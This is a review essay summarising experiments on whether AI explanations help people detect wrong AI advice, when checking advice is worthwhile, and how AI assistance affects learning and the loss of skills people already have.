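An explanation can expose a wrong answer only if the reader notices a flaw in the explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice such flaws. Each of 800 participants read one AI-written chain of reasoning that led to a verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

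People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the apparent successes were probably false alarms. Even so, they were much better at spotting a contradiction or an invented detail than a missing step.

This is unfortunate because missing steps were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six models. Some of these steps may have seemed too obvious to state, though, and a reader who fills in such a step herself has not really been fooled. The question also prompted people to look for an error. Chatbots don't normally prompt users to do this, so everyday users may notice even less.

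Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5% of the chains with phrases such as "without doubt" and 50.4% of those with words such as "might". These figures include the sound chains, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. The wording had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system.

People who noticed an error in a flawed chain agreed with its verdict less than people who missed it (3.30 against 4.08 on a seven-point scale). Those who missed it agreed about as much as people who read a sound chain. Noticing a flaw may have made people doubt the conclusion, but people who already disagreed with a verdict may also have searched harder for flaws. Since these were moral verdicts, the study can't show whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so.

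### A better result on law-test questions

The most favourable evidence for explanations comes from a study using questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people, in four groups of 20, ten logic questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

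| What participants saw | Right answers followed | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and a human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery means rejecting a wrong answer and then choosing the right one. It rose by 20 points with ChatGPT-5's explanations, whereas it would have fallen if they had only made people more willing to agree with the system. The group given these explanations was also the only one to score above 60%, which anyone could have scored by always following the system.

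Exact discernment figures aren't available, because someone who rejected a wrong answer may have chosen another wrong one. But people recovered from 47.5% of the wrong answers, so they followed at most 52.5% of them. Discernment with ChatGPT-5's explanations was therefore at least 36.7 points, far higher than in either table above, although the tasks and people were different.

The groups were small, and each had only 80 chances to recover from a wrong answer. People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations recovered 38 times, and people who saw only the answer recovered 22 times. The paper reports the same test result for recovery and for accuracy, which looks like a copying error, but a gap of 16 in 80 is larger than chance would usually produce. Even with the best explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

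The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 participants, those without AI got 24.6% right, and the groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding to the AI's bare answer made no clear difference. People given a language model's explanations followed 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences in recovery could be due to chance. In another study, 27 people saw the AI's answer to each puzzle, then its explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it at 48.8% but made them more confident.

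### Being able to check the explanation

One plausible reason for the law-test result is that people could check the explanations. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question and reject any that doesn't follow. The proof about odd numbers could be checked in the same way. With a used car, an explanation can point to the mileage and paint condition, but a reader who doesn't know the market can't tell what price they justify. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* interprets its own results similarly, citing work by Fok and Weld on whether people can use an explanation to verify an answer.

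The other experiments mostly fit this idea. In Kim and colleagues' study, people followed fewer wrong answers when they could see contradictions in the explanation or check it against sources. Park and colleagues' participants were worst at finding missing steps, because nothing on the page pointed to them.

The result for the visual puzzles is harder to explain, since they also contain everything needed to solve them. Perhaps people find it difficult to compare a verbal description of shapes and rotations with a picture. Haag suggests more generally that an explanation helps when its form suits the mental work a task requires. If so, whether feature weights are better than counterfactuals depends on the task.

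The comparison between puzzles and law questions has other weaknesses. The puzzle explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse. People could solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone, so they would have struggled to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. This would keep recovery low even if they were good at spotting errors.

The type of question can't be the full explanation either. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions in 2021, and found that explanations made people more likely to agree with advice whether it was right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that study, and these did less well than ChatGPT-5's. So the content or wording of an explanation probably matters, as well as whether people can check it.

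If explanations help by letting people check the advice, they should help a loan officer with some errors more than others. When an explanation cites a salary of 3,000 dollars and the payslip shows 30,000, the officer can compare the figure with the file. When an explanation predicts a default because the applicant's earnings are irregular, every detail may be accurate and the prediction still wrong, and the officer can't tell from the file. The applicant may know of a reason to doubt the prediction, such as a permanent contract she has just signed, but in these experiments only the person making the judgement saw the explanation.

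## What makes people check the advice

An explanation can expose a wrong recommendation only if someone examines it, which takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, whether that effort is worthwhile. Following the advice takes almost no effort, while verifying it or solving the problem oneself takes more time and effort. On this view, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much quicker and easier. Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

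### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

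The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The drawn path did not clearly change overreliance in the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the large mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A second experiment replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which give the same information but are tedious to follow. People overrelied more with the written directions than with the drawn path, and about as much as with no explanation.

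In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this display never followed a wrong recommendation. But the group was very small, and a real system that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead.

These results show that people catch more errors when errors are easier to see, which might be true even if nobody weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. Another experiment tested this weighing more directly by having 114 people solve large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was higher. In a further experiment, people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than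 in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

Mazes are a favourable case for checking advice because they have a definite answer and the drawn path contains everything a checker needs. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to uncertain or high-stakes decisions, or to explanations like SHAP's, which give only a rough idea of what influenced a model.

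### When a check is worth its cost

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose advice is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 60% of the errors, and avoiding an error is worth 50 units of effort. A check then brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6 units, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than 6 units of effort. An explanation that reduces the effort from 8 units to 4 therefore makes checking worthwhile. Reducing it from 4 to 2 makes checking easier but shouldn't change whether people check, because checking was already worthwhile. This may be why the drawn path made no difference in the small mazes.

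If the advice is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to 0.02 × 0.6 × 50 = 0.6 units, and even a check that costs 2 units isn't worthwhile. So the better an adviser gets, the less reason its users have to check it. A small improvement can increase the number of errors that get through. Suppose a check costs 5 units and a developer reduces the adviser's error rate from 20% to 16%.

| In 100 cases | Wrong 20% of the time | Wrong 16% of the time |
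|---|---|---|
| Benefit of one check | 6 units | 4.8 units |
| Does a check costing 5 units pay? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 16 |
| Cost of checks and errors | 500 + 400 = 900 units | 0 + 800 = 800 units |

The number of uncaught errors doubles, but the combined loss from errors and checking time falls because nobody checks. That is a good result if the person who would do the checking also suffers from the errors. In lending, the loan officer spends the time, but the applicant suffers most from a wrong refusal. If the applicant loses 50 units from a wrong refusal and the bank loses only 10, then at a 20% error rate the bank gains from a check only when the time it takes is worth less than 1.2 units. A bank that counts only its own losses will check much less than applicants would want.

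This calculation leaves out the risk that a user who checks will reject good advice. Suppose she rejects 5% of the correct recommendations she checks, and each of these mistakes also loses her 50 units. With an adviser that is wrong 20% of the time, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 50 = 2 units per check, which lowers the limit from 6 to 4. With an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, the average loss is 2.45 units, more than the 0.6 gained, so checking everything would do harm even if it took no time or effort.

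People who use a very accurate adviser therefore need to know where errors are likely. If it makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 15 of them are among the 100 cases it marks as low-confidence, the error rate in that group is 15%. Checking a case in that group gains 4.5 units and loses about 2.1, so it is worthwhile if the effort is valued at less than about 2.4 units.

### Advice that can be verified

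*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a stronger claim than Vasconcelos and colleagues do. It argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper compares this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each link once. A path through a maze is also hard to find but easy to check.

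Their evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They look for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In 24 of the tasks, they judge that the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and none of these tasks shows a clear benefit from explanations. Three of the 24 did show complementary performance, but they showed it without explanations too. In the other five tasks, including the mazes and some trivia questions, people could use the explanations to verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance.

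The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how the studies had turned out. Their hardest case is the LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, where they judged that the explanations didn't allow verification. Yet in Cohen and colleagues' later study, ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions helped people outscore the AI. Perhaps the newer explanations were easier to verify. To test that, researchers would need to measure how easily people can check an explanation, for instance by timing them, before finding out whether it helps.

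An explanation often lets a user check only part of an AI's answer. If the AI recommends a maze exit and the path it shows crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may still lead to that exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the user needs to see the shortest path to each. Explanations of the same form can also differ in how much they let a user verify. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted phrases in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may praise the special effects and then call the film terrible.

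Even a poor adviser is useful to people who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an image-sorting task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. It would be useless to anyone who had to rely on its record, but its explanations let users recognise its right answers. One user, Avery, is right 80% of the time alone. She accepts the AI's right answers and works out the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Another user, Blake, is right half the time alone and rises to 55%.

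For a single decision, Fok and Weld think verifiability matters more than faithfulness, as with the proof about odd numbers. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, and that auditors may need them.

No explanation can verify a credit forecast in this sense. Two applicants with identical files may get the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld use this example to argue that researchers shouldn't call reliance on the same advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would judge the officer by whether she follows whoever is more likely to be right, herself or the AI. She can still check details, such as the salary, against the file.

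### Answering before seeing the advice

Where checking can't be made easy, designers can make it harder to follow the advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One made people answer before they saw the advice and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

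The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. All the groups that received AI advice saw the same kind of explanation, which gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each suggested replacement. In the two ordinary designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. One of these designs also showed a note when the AI was uncertain. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were as follows.

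| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people working without AI still did far better on those questions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that when it was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The extra thought gained about as many right answers when the AI was wrong as it lost when the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong less often, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

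These figures combine the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences between the designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. A separate reason to prefer answering first is that it lets people see where they disagree with the system, and those cases are the most worth re-examining. Waiting does this only if people form an opinion while they wait.

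Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a design by customer ratings may therefore choose one whose users catch fewer of the AI's errors.

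Forcing designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement 11% of the time with these designs and 2% without them. Other people's rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups clearly got better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

### Evidence without a recommendation

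Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a more radical design called evaluative AI. The system presents evidence for and against each option and lets the person decide, rather than recommending an answer and then defending it. A loan officer inclined to refuse an application could ask what supports refusal and what counts against it, then do the same for approval.

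Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on weight of evidence, which measures how much more likely a piece of information is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If late payments are three times as common among people who later default as among people who repay, a late payment is evidence for default. If a permanent contract is half as common among defaulters, it is evidence against default. In the experiments, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this design than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people who saw recommendations.

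This result is better than that of the forcing designs, since accuracy rose as well. But the officer can still take a shortcut when she sees evidence for and against. If the screen shows six points for refusal and one for approval, she can count them and treat the majority as a recommendation. The points may also be hard to verify. She can confirm the late payment, but she has to trust the system about how common late payments are among defaulters.

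*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. It suggests the effort is worthwhile for experts who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made in large numbers. A bank with thousands of small loans might therefore keep recommendations for most and use evaluative AI for the few where an error would be very costly.

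### Evidence beside the verdict

Designers can also keep the recommendation and make the evidence easy to open. In Kim and colleagues' study, most people never clicked on the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) put two short evidence documents one click away, in the same window as an AI's verdict on a factual claim. Each of 208 people judged eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it takes to build. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's level of certainty. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation, which either gave reasons for the verdict or described what made the AI more or less certain.

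This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Clicking took little effort, which probably helped, but the task was also different. Participants imagined that their job was to publish fact-checks, and chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In pilot sessions, where people judged the claims themselves, some had concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit for each claim.

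Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that saw them. Yet the groups used the AI's advice in much the same way.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
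| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

Explanations may have saved people some reading without making them worse at judging the verdict. People also rated explanations more helpful than messages that only restated the verdict and its certainty.

People in every group were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and the paper attributes this to their access to the evidence. The experiment can't establish this because every group had that access. Testing it would require a group that saw the same verdicts without the evidence. The options people were given also made caution easy, since they could reject a wrong verdict without finding the right one. When the verdict was right, they still asked for more research 27% of the time, which would take hours in a newsroom.

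*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a later version of the study, adds that people used the AI's verdict in 50% of cases when they said they had relied on the evidence and in 64% when they had not. People may have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the AI, as those with less trust in the system relied on the evidence more often.

Easy access to evidence doesn't guarantee that people will check advice well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to assume the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants complained that they couldn't fully trust the evidence without knowing where it came from. Some treated statistics as a sign of quality, so a misleading document full of numbers might well have convinced them.

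### Finding out whether the advice was right

To decide when advice is worth checking, people need some idea of how often the adviser is wrong and how good they themselves are at catching its errors. They can learn both from outcome feedback, which means being told the right answer after each case. Participants in the maze experiments practised with such feedback before the main test, but most studies of AI advice don't offer it.

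*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI and worse when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence figures accounted for the differences between studies.

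Berger and colleagues found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies included feedback. They report their estimates for conditions with explanations in standard deviations, and a negative estimate means that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Explanations shown | Estimate | 95% interval | Number of results |
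|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Without feedback, the combination clearly did worse. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between the two is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

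The −0.31 comes from a comparison with the better partner working alone, not with the same advice unexplained, so it doesn't mean that explanations did harm. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person improves from 70% to 85% with its help, the result still counts as a failure by this measure. Haag's meta-analysis, which compared explained with unexplained advice, found a slight benefit from explanations.

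The contrast between studies also can't show that feedback caused the better results, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Immediate feedback is easiest to give on tasks with clear answers, which may also be the tasks where people can verify an explanation. Studies with feedback may also have used less accurate AI systems, which people find easier to outperform. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, such as the type of task, and the direction of the results held. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded characteristics. The 24 results with both feedback and explanations also come from at most ten studies, so one or two unusual studies could have a large effect.

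An experiment could settle the question by giving everyone the same task and the same AI, and assigning explanations and feedback randomly and independently. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should improve decisions much more among people who get feedback than among those who don't.

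## What people can do without the adviser afterwards

A loan officer who follows every recommendation of a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, however little she knows about lending. Her results with the system therefore show almost nothing about what she understands. To test her understanding, someone has to give her new cases without the system. If she has grasped the reasons behind its recommendations, she should do better on these cases than she did before using it, and better than a colleague who saw the same recommendations without reasons.

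Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have, and show much less about whether they are forming new ones.

Testing people without the adviser can reveal three problems. A trainee may never have learned to assess an application, an experienced officer may have lost the ability, and either may misjudge how good she is. To show that the trainee failed to learn, researchers need a similar group who practised in another way. To show that the officer lost a skill, they need to know how well she did before she got used to the system. To show misjudgement, they need to compare people's confidence with their results.

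### Explaining a likely mistake

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the content of an explanation affects what people learn from it. The study asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants did five cases alone, then 14 with a simulated AI that was right in 10 of them, then another five alone, except for one group that had no AI at any point.

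One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. In an ordinary explanation, it lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity, its benefits and the option of doing it indoors in a group. In a contrastive explanation, it says that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, but that pilates is better because it does more for flexibility. To predict the mistake people were likely to make, the researchers trained a second model on the choices of people who had worked without AI.

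| Group | Right answers during the 14 cases | Right answers alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 57% | 43% |

The three groups with AI had nearly identical results while they were using it and differed only on the unaided test. On that test, people who had seen the contrast with a likely mistake scored 8 percentage points higher than people who had seen ordinary explanations, a difference of less than half a question out of five. People who had seen ordinary explanations scored 7 points higher than people who had no AI, but this difference was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20% during the main task, but only from the groups with AI, which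 may make AI look better in that comparison.

The evidence is weaker that the explanation has to anticipate the person's mistake. Another group, which saw a contrast with a randomly picked exercise, scored 41%, and the 6-point gap between this group and the one that saw a contrast with a likely mistake could be due to chance. A random exercise was often a fairly sensible choice in this task, so the two designs were not very different. The study also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so it can't show how much people learned from the AI's answers alone.

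Learning more did not help people catch the AI's errors. They followed 58% of its wrong recommendations whether they saw ordinary explanations or ones that drew a contrast with a likely mistake. Across all the groups with AI, people got 14% of those cases right, compared with 29% for people working alone. How competent people felt was also uncorrelated with how much they learned. The experiment took one short session, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted.

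### Right answers with wrong reasons

An adviser can be right and still give a bad reason. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what people learn from such an adviser in *Don't Be Fooled*. They had 160 people, in four groups of 40, classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The advice came from GPT-4o and was always right, but in one group the explanations described features of the wrong style.

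| Group | With the adviser | Alone afterwards | Change from the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

The tests by Spitzer and colleagues do not support their conclusion that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task alone. After the AI was withdrawn, people who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the advice. The wrong-explanation group scored 9 points lower than people who had seen correct explanations, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper also cites how far scores fell when the AI was withdrawn, which is a poor measure of harm because the earlier scores were high mainly thanks to the AI's answers.

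There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected how people thought about the styles. At the end, participants described each style in writing, and a language model scored the descriptions against the correct features. The group given wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, and the group given only advice averaged 62.4%. The gaps between the wrong-explanation group and the other two groups could be chance. So some people could apparently label the buildings about as well as others but had worse reasons for their labels. A loan officer in that position might do well on ordinary applications and go wrong on an unusual one, though the experiment did not include unusual cases.

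The group that saw correct explanations got the highest final score, but it had also started ahead, and it improved no more than the group that saw only the advice. This result does not support the hope that judging reasons teaches people the subject. A recommendation that is always right works as a labelled example, and people can learn to recognise a style from labelled examples without being told the rule. If the adviser were sometimes wrong, some of those labels would be false. The study took about 15 minutes and covered three styles, so correct explanations may still help with harder subjects or longer practice.

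### Getting the answer or working it out

In these two experiments, people had to give an answer every time, even if they only copied it. A chatbot can take over more of the work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some used their usual books and notes, some used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of the answer.

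During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions and common student mistakes, so the hints may not fully explain its better results. The exam came soon after practice, and the study used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

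A system built for teaching may help people learn more than a plain assistant does. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from its AI learning environment than from a plain assistant (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). They gained 0.34 standard deviations more from it than from a language model acting as a teacher, but that interval included zero. These are the developers' own results for learning measured immediately afterwards.

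Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) ran a similar test with adults learning something for work. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, 52 mostly junior programmers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library they did not know. As in the school study, one group had an AI assistant that could write the code on request, and the other had none. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code.

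The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions many readers' conclusion that the study proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The study doesn't show that AI made the programmers slower, and its quiz measured knowledge of one new library rather than general ability.

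The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
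| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows, who asked for explanations or asked about concepts, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but people chose how to work, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more capable from the start. The most successful pattern also comes from only two people. Still, the table shows that having AI available does not always prevent learning, and that people who ask for explanations may learn about as much as people who work alone, but not more.

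Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran a related experiment later the same year with 54 computer science students, each of whom built a web game. Both groups had AI. One used an agent that edited the code directly, while the other used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and produced more accurate code, but they showed much less understanding of it when questioned afterwards.

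The agent showed its users each edit for approval and summarised what it had done, so they had explanations throughout. Those who pasted in the task description and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. Beginners who used the agent submitted code as accurate as experts' code but knew less about how it worked, so a manager who looked only at the finished code could not have told the two groups apart.

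When both groups extended their own programs without the agent, the agent's users did slightly better because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent's users did worse. The study used GPT-4.1, an older model, and some of its questions tested whether people recognised pieces of their code, which favours those who typed it themselves.

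Records from outside the laboratory are larger but harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Users chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the slower improvement may be because weaker learners used it more.

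### Losing a skill already held

None of these experiments shows people losing an ability, because the programmers did not know Trio beforehand and the students were learning new material. Evidence of loss has to come from people who already had the skill.

The best-known recent example is from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four centres in Poland introduced an AI system for spotting suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, doctors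 missed adenomas in about 6 more patients in every 100 after the AI was introduced.

The researchers compared different patients at different times and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have adapted or got worse. The system marked places on a screen without giving reasons, so the study did not test whether explanations would have helped.

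Buçinca and colleagues cite a second case, from accounting, in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm that had used software to manage its fixed assets for years. Staff had lost some of their accounting skill, which became apparent only when the firm stopped using the software. This is probably typical, since people are unlikely to notice the loss while a tool does the work for them.

One plausible cause is lack of practice. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said that with AI they spent less time reading documentation, stepping through code to see what it did and talking problems over with colleagues. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before, so not every kind of practice had disappeared. The survey recorded programmers'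 impressions of their work and did not measure their skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* says that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Knowing how good one is

Someone who lacks a skill can still make good decisions if she knows she lacks it and hands the case to someone or something better. Explanations may help people judge when to do this, even when they teach nothing about the task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals chose, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Some first saw graphs of how the AI's predictions generally depended on each feature, such as the size of an apartment. They did not see the AI's prediction for a case before deciding whether to delegate it.

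In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of apartments. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the actual price.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the AI's general logic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Cases delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all cases | €335,426 | €183,929 |

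The agents did not get measurably better at pricing apartments, but they became less overconfident. They also delegated more to the AI, and their combined results with it improved greatly. They would have done better still by delegating everything, because the AI alone had an average error of €113,524.

In the second experiment, 200 people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers would repay loans and said how confident they were about each one. Their answers show whether they knew which cases they were good at. On the harder loans, which people in an earlier test had judged correctly 46.2% of the time, explanations lowered average confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. On the easier ones, which people had judged correctly 80.5% of the time, confidence fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. The gap in confidence between easier and harder loans therefore grew from about 2 points to about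 5, but the gap in accuracy was about 34. With explanations, people became slightly more aware of where they were weak, but mostly they became less confident overall.

Confidence on the easier loans was already too low, and the explanations lowered it further. General doubt helped because most of these professionals had been overconfident. It could do harm where people are better than they think, or where the AI relies on a misleading pattern. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the person's own, but people can't tell from a difference alone which logic is wrong.

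People do not always notice what they have failed to learn. In Bastani and colleagues' study, the students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others. The programmers in Balepur and colleagues' study did report understanding their code less when they used the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

### Which skills can people give up?

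A lower score without the adviser is a harm only if somebody will need the skill. People gave up long division by hand and navigation by the stars with little regret, and a bank may not care whether its officers can calculate a credit score on paper. If a system is always available and more accurate than the officers, they could spend their time on something more useful than preserving that skill.

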